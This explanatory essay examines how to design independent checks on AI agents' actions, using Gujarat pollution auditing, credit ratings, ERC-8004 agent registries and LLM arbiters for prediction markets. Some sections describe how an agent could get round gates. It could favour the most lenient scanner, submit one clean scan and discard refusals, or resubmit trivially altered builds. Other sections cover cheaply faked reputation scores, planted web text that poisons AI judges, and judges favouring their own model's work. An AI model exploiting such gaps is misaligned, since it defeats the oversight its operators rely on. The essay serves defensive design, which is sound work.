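Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

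Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, where the auditors had no reason to expect it.

### What the auditors reported and what the colleges found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

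Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters on the day and switched them off afterwards. That might explain some of the gap, but not why so many readings fell just below the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors seem to have written down a passing number without finding out whether the plant was dirty or clean.

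Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the colleges' readings were within the limit, compared with about 85 percent of the auditors'. The new rules cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The result therefore can't be due to better firms joining the new system.

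About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and nearly all of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of the cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of those where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An automated gate, however, would refuse a request that narrowly fails just as it would refuse one that fails badly.

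### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the samples.

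That is reasoning, though the data contain some clues. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus worked, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Higher pay alone looks like a poor explanation, because an auditor who started doing the work properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received only about 21,000 more.

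An organisation that copies only the random assignment therefore has no grounds to expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

### After the trial

Gujarat's regulator adopted two of the changes in early 2015, assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits whom. But 3ie, which helped fund the trial, found that on-site re-checks had still not begun in 2019. Officials reviewed the audit reports instead, which is unlikely to expose an invented pollution reading that looks plausible.

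The later evidence is thin and not very encouraging. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report, India's national auditor (CAG) examined 26 of the scheme's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. The air readings by the scheme's auditors did not match those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors, and the regulator had not asked the auditors about missing emissions data. But the sample, unlike the trial's, included power plants and refineries, and honest readings can differ when emissions vary from day to day. No published study appears to have repeated the trial's measurements, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

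India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025, which provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports.

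### When reputation fails

Auditors often reply that they would never risk their reputation for one client. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro examined this argument in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) for credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to rate their bonds. An issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can decline to buy it and try another agency.

Suppose an agency privately concludes that an investment is bad. In simplified form, it gains by rating the investment as good when

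φ > e × p × ρ

Here φ is the fee, e is the chance that the agency's assessment is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is what the agency loses in reputation if an investment it praised defaults. If e is 90 percent, p is 20 percent and ρ is $1 million, the expected loss from a false rating is $180,000, which is more than a $100,000 fee. In a boom, when bad investments default only 5 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to $45,000 and the false rating becomes profitable.

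Reputation therefore protects least where mistakes are rarely discovered. It also fails when a client brings a lot of repeat business, or when many investors trust ratings without checking them, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer. A gate is like the most trusting investor because it accepts every valid signature from a registered attester. A false "no vulnerabilities" attestation may not harm the scanner's reputation for years if no attacker finds the flaw.

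Reputation did have some value in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old rules. Fifteen of the firms underreported pollution on average, seven by a statistically significant amount, but a few were accurate and still found clients. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired them to impress the regulator, whose head said it knew the good auditors from the bad. With so few firms, this is only suggestive. Reputation also has this value only if an official gives more weight to a respected auditor's report, so a gate that treats all registered attesters alike gives an honest client no reason to pay for a strict one.

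### An agent that picks its own attesters

In the Zero-Trust Action Hub's deployment example, each condition has a single attester, so the agent has nobody else to ask. Suppose instead that an organisation registers ten security scanners, run by different companies, and accepts a clean result from any one of them. If each wrongly approves a bad request with probability 0.05, and their errors are independent, an agent that asks them in turn will get an approval with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, even if all ten companies are honest.

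The result depends on the assumption that the scanners' errors are independent, which helps the agent because any single approval is enough. If all ten scanners used the same database and made the same mistakes, asking ten would be no better for the agent than asking one, and the figure would stay at 5 percent. The effect runs in the opposite direction from the KelpDAO case. A common-cause failure weakens a gate that needs several attesters to agree. Real scanners' errors would probably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical.

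Requiring more approvals helps, but less than it seems to if the agent can still choose among the ten. The table again assumes independent errors.

| Approvals required | Bad request passes if the gate assigns the attesters | Bad request passes if the agent may ask all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.2% |

Two assigned attesters are safer here than three that the agent picks. Letting the agent pick is riskier still if one attester is lenient. If nine scanners wrongly approve 5 percent of bad requests and a tenth approves half, an agent that asks all ten gets a bad request approved 68 percent of the time. An agent that has learned which scanner is lenient gets approval half the time with a single request.

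A coding agent trying to get its builds deployed could come to favour whichever scanner refuses least, even without intending to cheat. If scanners earn a fee per scan, the most lenient company then gets most of the money. A human plant manager might call three or four auditors, but an agent could query all ten scanners in minutes for every build.

The Hub's completeness check would not reveal any of this. The agent carries the evidence, so it could submit one clean scan and discard nine bad ones. Bolton and colleagues found a similar gap in a reform that New York's attorney general negotiated with the rating agencies, under which issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still publish only the best one. Preventing that requires every rating to be disclosed. A gate could get the same protection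 if attesters sent it every result directly, including refusals.

### Assigned attesters, central payment and spot checks

A gate that copied the Gujarat trial would draw an attester at random after the agent declared its intent, and it would have to keep the same attester for that request. If the agent can withdraw and get a new attester each time, ten attempts bring the figure back to 40 percent. The agent could also make a trivial change to the build and present it as new, so the gate would need to record earlier refusals and show them to the next attester.

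The fee would be the same for an approval and a refusal, cover the cost of a proper check, and come from a budget that neither the agent nor its team controls. An attester paid in advance may still do a careless check, which is one reason for spot checks. If the gate's operator re-checks 20 percent of attestations at random, an attester that files ten false ones has only about an 11 percent chance of having none of them re-checked. An attester must also lose something for a false attestation, such as its place on the list or, in the designs with slashing, its stake.

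Software is easier to re-check than plant emissions because a second scanner can examine exactly the same build, whereas the colleges measured different air from the auditors. If an action is irreversible, the second check would still need to happen before it.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI companies, cites a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Rotating attesters limits this leniency, but each new attester has to learn the system from scratch. The paper also describes an audit of Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the questions. Similarly, an agent that cannot choose its attester might still choose which files the attester sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes limiting how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client.

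These repairs shift trust to whoever assigns the attesters, pays them and checks their work. Whoever runs the draw could steer requests to a friendly attester, and the administrator could let one company register under several names. If that company held seven of the ten places on the list, it would receive 70 percent of the requests even from a fair draw. Whoever sets the fee could push it below the cost of an honest check, and the checker could take a bribe or copy the first result.

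In the trial, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, and the colleges that re-measured pollution were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they were not competing for the work. A company would have to find people with as little at stake. Its security department might assign the auditors, its finance department pay them, and an outside firm re-check their work, but this would achieve little if all three answered to the executive who wanted the software released.

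Re-checks are also the easiest part to drop, since the gate keeps working without them and the savings are immediate. The organisation could require the outside firm to report monthly how many re-checks it did, and block high-risk actions if there were too few.

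## ERC-8004: public registries that vouch for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for blockchain registries that list AI agents and store other parties' reports about them. In Gujarat, a regulator could assign an auditor to each plant, but nobody has that authority over two agents from different companies that meet online, so each needs another way to judge whether the other is reliable. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025 so that such agents could find and hire each other without prior trust.

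According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the project's coordinators come from the wallet company MetaMask and the Ethereum Foundation, and its co-authors come from Google and the exchange Coinbase. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, but 0G Labs (2026) still described the standard as a draft in July.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and lists its internet addresses. The reputation registry stores feedback, which is a reviewer's attestation about how the agent performed. The validation registry lets an agent's owner ask a validator to check a particular job, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100.

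Users have to build their own gates on top of the registries, which do not block or release anything themselves. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* gives the example of a buyer and a seller who distrust each other. The buyer pays into a smart contract, which could release the money when a group of voters approves the work, when a third party reruns the job and confirms the result, or when the seller proves that the job ran on protected hardware. A simpler gate might let an agent hire only sellers with an average score above 90.

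Registration gives an agent an "identity", but its owner can still put a different model behind the same address or sell the registration with its reviews attached. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. One critic in the *ERC-8004* forum called the standard a registry of service addresses because it does not define what an agent is.

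### Many registrations, few working agents

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files these records pointed to and examined payments to agents. The figures below come from the October revision of the study, which first appeared in June.

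| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

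The study's abstract calls the services in the second row "live", but the study counted any agent whose file declared a service, whether or not it worked. The share with a working service is probably lower. ASPERN, a company that monitors automated investment funds, contacted 2,579 agent hosts, and only 683 answered.

Many registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent never had a registration file. Files are more common on BNB Smart Chain, but many came from templates. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is shared by 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Reserving a name before launching an agent is legitimate, but it means registration counts greatly overstate how many agents are available for hire. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* separately examined 34,019 agents and found that 95 percent had no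 recorded clients.

### How reliable the Sybil figures are

Xiong and colleagues identified Sybil reviewers by tracing who first funded their accounts. A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay transaction fees, so another account has to send it some. The researchers traced these first payments to their source and grouped reviewers who shared one. They excluded payments from smart contracts, which may serve many unrelated people.

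Accounts funded from the same source do not necessarily have the same owner. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay many customers from one ordinary account, so two strangers who bought ether at the same exchange can look like one person. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate and do not discuss exchange accounts. The method can also miss Sybil identities, because a careful operator can fund each account from a different source.

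The payment records are another reason for caution. On Base, 669 pieces of feedback cited a payment the researchers could find on the blockchain, and at least 612 of these came from flagged reviewers. Nearly all the payments went into one shared escrow contract, so they cannot be matched to particular agents. The reviewers may have been paying their own agents, or they may have been real customers whose accounts the same platform had funded.

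It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback on that chain. Of their scores, 73 percent were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

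This is strong evidence of automation, but the aim was not always to inflate scores. Among agents that still had other reviews after the researchers removed the flagged ones, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum.

Even without the Sybil figures, there would be reason not to rely on the scores, because more than 98 percent of feedback on all three blockchains cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents commonly use.

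### The price of a good score

The reputation contract accepts almost any number as a rating and reports a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target τ. Its value has to be

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

For example, an agent with nine ratings averaging 60 can reach an average of 90 with one new rating of 360. In the other direction, Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would lower the most-reviewed agent in their data from an average of 99.9 across 1,552 ratings to zero.

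If the contract capped ratings at 100, the agent with nine ratings would need 27 more ratings, all of 100, to reach an average of 90. But most agents have so few ratings that a cap makes little difference. The median agent on each blockchain needs only one extra rating of 100 to reach the same average.

The cost of corruption is therefore usually the fee for posting one review. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, or about 259 times the fee. The sums are small, and the study did not test whether manipulation had caused anyone a financial loss. But the fee would be the same if a gate used the score to decide whether to allow an $80,000 payment.

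Even honest ratings can be hard to compare, because reviewers use different scales. Some ratings are revenues in dollars or response times, and reviews with the same label may be out of 5 or out of 100. If one reviewer gives an agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100, the raw scores average 52.5.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a fixed scale for each kind of feedback and replacing the plain average with a median or trimmed average. A median protects against a single absurd value, but not against an attacker with many accounts. If the earlier agent's nine ratings were all 60, ten new ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100. They would cost about 55 cents on Ethereum, less than the cost of the 27 ratings needed to move a capped average to 90.

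They therefore also recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers funded by the same source, and tying feedback to a verified payment or task. Under the payment rule, owners could still pay their own agents from a second account and get the money back. If a marketplace kept 5 percent of each sale, a fake $100 purchase would cost $5, which is much more than today's fee but still cheap for a seller hoping to win a large contract.

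A further recommendation is to require a stake that reviewers lose if somebody successfully disputes their feedback, which again depends on a final reviewer.

*AgentValve* instead has agents limit how much they trust one another. An attacker can create thousands of accounts that vouch for each other, but this does not increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to the group. The protection depends on honest agents setting those limits carefully.

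### Who filters the feedback

The standard's defence is that it supplies raw data for others to filter. A later version, published on Ethereum's standards site, concedes that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations and says the standard's contribution is to "make signals public and use the same schema". The defence has some merit, since Xiong and colleagues could expose the linked accounts because the records were public. A private ratings company could have kept such records hidden.

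Users still have to filter the reviews themselves, because the current contracts return an average only if the user supplies a list of reviewers to count. A carelessly written program can request the names of everyone who reviewed an agent and submit them all, which produces the unfiltered average again. Useful filtering requires a list of credible reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services the standard relies on to rate reviewers do not yet exist.

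Some companies already filter the registry's scores or replace them with their own. Quicknode's registry explorer (2026) averages only scores between 0 and 100 that reviewers have not withdrawn. This excludes a rating of −155,000 but not a fake 100. Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score. An agent that uses either service relies on that company's judgement, much as an investor relies on a credit rating agency. If the rated agents also pay the company, it has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the issuers it rates.

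Anyone relying on the registries also has to trust whoever controls the contracts. Chain.Love's version, on the Filecoin blockchain, is upgradeable and lists a single owner address. *ERC-8004 in production* warns that with one registry per blockchain, a single owner controls the identity of every agent there. Anyone who stole that owner's key might be able to change the rules for all of them at once, as the attackers did at Drift.

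### The validation registry

Validation is meant to provide stronger evidence than reviews, but it was still in testing in the first half of 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry only on test networks in April, while a working group settled the rules for hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks they studied by mid-May. 0G Labs installed only the identity and reputation registries on its own blockchain, a deployment that joined the official list in June.

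The published design lets an agent's owner choose the validator, which is the arrangement the Gujarat trial replaced. It has one protection that the Zero-Trust Action Hub lacks, a public record of every request, so a buyer can see if an agent asked ten validators and only one approved. An owner can get around this by consulting validators privately first, or by registering a new agent with an empty record.

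### Running the job again

One form of validation is to rerun the job and compare the results. The validator can be a single trusted party, a committee or a service whose members put up stake. Rerunning works best when the same input always gives the same output. A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum objected that the same agent, given the same task on two machines, will almost never produce identical results. The validator therefore needs the same model, settings and random numbers, and often similar hardware. Otherwise it needs a rule for how much difference to accept, and whoever writes that rule helps decide which results pass.

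Rerunning every job also roughly doubles the computation required. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, AgentChain's developers describe a method that requires less. A worker deposits collateral and submits a result, which becomes final unless a watcher disputes it, normally within 24 hours. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly divide the computation into eight parts and find the part where they first disagree. Eleven rounds can narrow 4 billion steps to one, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. The contract then checks that step, and the loser forfeits their deposit. The developers have connected this system to the validation registry on a test network.

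The buyer has to trust that at least one honest watcher will rerun the job and object in time. If a rerun costs $2 and catching a false result pays $100, checking is worthwhile only when more than 2 percent of results are false. If 1 percent are false, a watcher who checks everything loses $1 per job on average. Watchers may then stop checking, and a large deposit does not deter a worker who expects nobody to check. A system could instead pay for random re-checks whether or not they find anything, as the Gujarat trial did.

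### Evidence from the hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved program's. The buyer trusts the manufacturer to design its chips properly and certify only genuine ones, and trusts whoever approved the program.

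A developer in the *ERC-8004* forum reports that checking this evidence in a smart contract can easily exceed the blockchain's limit on computation, and recommends doing the checks elsewhere in batches. Marlin, which sells hardware attestation for agents, describes a validator that checks the work outside the blockchain and posts the result. If the contract doesn't check the proof itself, the buyer must also trust that validator.

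The buyer also depends on whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker could get past the protection by placing an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. In some attacks, they recovered the keys that sign attestations. An operator with such a key could produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in the protected area. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

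This is a particular problem for a registry that lists agents run by strangers. If a seller runs an agent on its own server, the seller is best placed to attack the hardware, yet the attestation is supposed to establish that seller's honesty. Requiring the agent to run in a large cloud company's data centre reduces that risk, but the buyer must then trust the cloud company and its staff.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

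With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer does not have to trust the machine that runs the model. The seller runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a particular output follows from a particular input and a model with a given fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. The Hub can use similar evidence to confirm that an agent ran an approved calculation.

The buyer still relies on the proof system and the software that implements it, since a bug could allow a false proof to pass. The statement being proved matters just as much. A proof that the model with fingerprint A produced the output is of little use if nobody has confirmed that fingerprint A belongs to the model the seller advertised. If the statement doesn't cover the agent's instructions, the seller could run the advertised model with instructions to favour the seller's own products.

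### The right model can make the wrong decision

At best, all three methods show that a given model produced a given output from a given input, but not that the input was true or that the decision was good.

Suppose a seller's agent uses a well-tested model to approve invoices, and somebody gives it a forged delivery receipt. The model approves the payment. A validator who reruns the job with the same receipt gets the same approval, the processor signs a genuine report, and a zero-knowledge proof passes every check. If the receipt is genuine but the model misreads it, three honest validators who rerun the same model with the same settings will reproduce the mistake, which is a common-cause failure.

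Proof of which model ran is still useful because it can stop a seller from advertising a good model and secretly using a cheaper one. If tests showed that the advertised model wrongly approves one invoice in 200, the proof gives the buyer reason to expect a similar error rate on similar invoices, but it does not help the buyer find the wrong approvals.

A decision can also be sensible but unauthorised. One participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion points out that when an agent acts for somebody else, a validator must also check that it had permission and stayed within its limits. OmniClaw, a payment tool built on the standard, handles this with a separate gate. Its agents never hold the payment keys, and a program controlled by the human owner enforces spending limits and a list of approved recipients. The registry helps the owner decide which strangers to put on that list. A fake reputation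 could still get a thief approved, but the spending limit would cap the loss.

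## Language models as arbiters of disputed facts

Rerunning a model can't show whether its decision was right, and some developers want a language model to settle that question too. The gated action is usually a payout, and the attestation is the model's ruling on what happened.

Language models are attractive as arbiters mainly for their speed and low cost. A UMA vote takes days, which is too long for agents that trade with each other in seconds. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed contracts in 2026 by early June, according to The Defiant. UMA (2025) has tried an AI agent that proposes answers, with humans still overseeing it, and reported more than 90 percent accuracy.

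Voters may also have bets on the answer, the political economist Andrew Hall argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. He proposes that a contract's creator record an exact model version and prompt on the blockchain before anyone bets. The model owns no tokens, and traders who dislike the arrangement can stay away. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge must be predictable, even if it is imperfect.

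Traders can adjust the price they pay to account for a predictable flaw in an arbiter, but a company that uses the arbiter to gate an agent's actions can't protect itself this way. If the agent can predict which weak receipts the arbiter will accept, it can submit those.

Recording a model's name also doesn't oblige the provider to keep running that model unchanged. *Introducing Judge*, by the AI infrastructure company Gensyn, points out that providers update closed models silently and that outsiders can't reliably reproduce the models' answers. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* replies to Hall that AI judges would help only if others could reproduce their decisions.

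### Agreement with UMA

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on past Polymarket disputes. They searched 140,582 events in October 2025, found 558 with disputes, and kept the 259 that had reached a final result. Each model could search the web and judged every contract three times under Polymarket's rules, with the majority answer taken as its verdict.

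| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The last row shows that a model can answer consistently and still contradict the result. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer three times on 223 contracts but matched only 185 results, so it contradicted the result all three times on at least 38 contracts.

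The prompt included an instruction to use only information available before UMA's decision, but Wen and colleagues describe no filter that would have blocked newer pages. A model could therefore have found a report of the result and repeated it. They also don't report how many contracts ended in each answer, so it is unclear how well a program that always answered No would have scored.

Even without these problems, agreement with UMA measures accuracy only where UMA was right. In the dispute over Ukraine's minerals, for example, a model that got the facts right would have counted as wrong. If UMA's results were right 90 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, a model that matched 89.58 percent of them could have been right between 79.6 percent of the time, if it repeated all of UMA's errors, and 99.6 percent, if it avoided them all.

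Some of the results probably didn't come from a vote, because the typical history in the study has only one challenge and a vote normally needs two.

The same study tested whether models could predict disputes from a contract's wording. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A platform therefore can't rely on these models to identify in advance which contracts need a more careful reviewer.

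All the models tested were available by 2025. Newer ones may well read rules more accurately, but no published study appears to have repeated this test with them.

### Three arbiters instead of one

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models do better than one on 1,189 yes-or-no Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. For each question, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B received the same web sources, up to ten in total. The search tool excluded pages published more than a day after the resolution date, which is a firmer control than an instruction in a prompt. Kota counted Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers, so the accuracy results also measure agreement with Kalshi.

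The best single model scored 82.4 percent, a majority vote scored 82.9 percent, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence scored 83.4 percent. A majority vote would have reached about 91 percent if the models' errors had been independent, but when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Kalshi had ruled Yes. According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate bill would add more than $200 billion in cuts. All three models interpreted these figures correctly but answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

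Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again, but they scored only 76.1 percent. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments. The thesis's counts don't support that well, because models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times. Most of the gap with the independent test must have existed in the first round, before the models saw each other's answers. Kota describes that round as identical to the independent test, so the cause is unclear.

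Disagreement was more useful as a warning than as a way to find the answer.

| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, with high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest, about 53 percent, to people. If those people were right 95 percent of the time, the whole system would be right about 96 percent of the time. But Kota set the confidence threshold at the median of these same questions, so the threshold might work less well on new ones. The first group also contains 12 wrong answers, and nothing in the models' answers would alert anyone to them.

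### Errors the agent and its arbiter share

A gate calls its arbiter after the agent has decided to act, so the arbiter's overall error rate matters less than its error rate on the false claims that the agent accepted.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a way to calculate this. Let p be the share of false claims that each of two models accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both models accept a given false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that the arbiter accepts a false claim that the agent has already accepted:

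p + ρ(1 − p)

If the agent and the arbiter each accept 5 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, the arbiter misses 5 percent of the agent's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, it misses 39 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues found this average correlation between models of the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Between families the average was 0.26, and at that level the arbiter would still miss 30 percent. The researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. In the models' written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Correlations may differ for receipts and invoices, so a company would need to measure them on its own documents.

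Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

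*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models as arbiters won't necessarily make their errors more independent. Replacing an old arbiter with a better one can still be worthwhile, because the better one makes fewer errors.

### When the arbiter judges its own work

The agent and its arbiter may be copies of the same model, since a company that likes one model will often use it for both jobs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges on tasks where a program could check the answer. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed output if it had written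 it, although it was 97 percent accurate overall and seldom made this error with other models' work.

None of these judges had money at stake, so a model can be biased without a financial interest. Hiding the author's name may not remove much of the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8 percent.

Other studies conflict with these. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own work and nine marked it down. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. A second session of the same model can also be useful. Sion and April found that one wrote better tests than the session that had built the software. The sensible course is to test the particular pair of models on cases with known answers.

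### Text planted for the arbiter to read

Someone who wants a false ruling can change what the model reads without changing the model itself. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three AI systems that search the web and write reports. The researchers added a passage of about 130 words to the end of real forum threads. The passage made up less than 4 percent of the text the systems retrieved, but when a system retrieved it, its content appeared in the final report 30 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the system.

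Those systems wrote reports and didn't rule on disputes, but *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) reviews studies in which planted documents changed the verdicts of AI fact-checkers. Kota's three models read the same sources, so one planted page could mislead all three. Kota acknowledges this risk but didn't test it.

Some sources are easier to corrupt than others. Posting a false forum comment is easy, while getting a false story into a major newspaper is much harder. False reports can also fool human voters, and Hall describes a Polymarket contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which somebody allegedly edited. But if the model and prompt are public, as Hall proposes, an attacker can privately test different texts on the model until one works, which isn't possible with a panel of jurors.

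False evidence can also appear without an attacker. A Tow Center analysis, *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), found that Polymarket's AI-written news timelines cited stories that didn't exist. An arbiter that searches the web might treat such a timeline as a source.

A company can restrict its arbiter to signed documents from registered attesters. This keeps out strangers' web pages, but the arbiter then depends again on attesters such as the warehouse clerk.

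### AI rulings that already release money

On 22 April 2026, Gensyn launched Delphi, a betting platform where AI models settle the bets. Anyone can open a market there. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, the market's creator chooses the judge from a list of models and writes its prompt from a template. The creator also keeps a position in the market. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that creators earn 1.5 percent of the trading volume once the market settles.

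Whoever writes the prompt for a language model judge can profit from its ruling by slanting a definition to produce the answer they want, without tampering with the model itself. Traders are protected only if they read the prompt and notice the slant.

Some Delphi markets use open models as judges and let anyone rerun the ruling, though a rerun would repeat any mistake caused by a slanted prompt. AI agents can also trade on Delphi, and Gensyn calls the combination of AI traders and AI judges "a closed loop". A trading agent built on the same model as the judge might profit by predicting the judge's mistakes. Gensyn gives no accuracy figures for its judges. Its investors include a16z crypto, which published Hall's proposal.

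*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for payments between agents, gives an arbiter even more power. A client locks up a payment, a provider submits the work, and a single evaluator, which can be a program, decides whether to release the money. The draft warns that a malicious evaluator can rule however it likes, and it includes no way to dispute the ruling.

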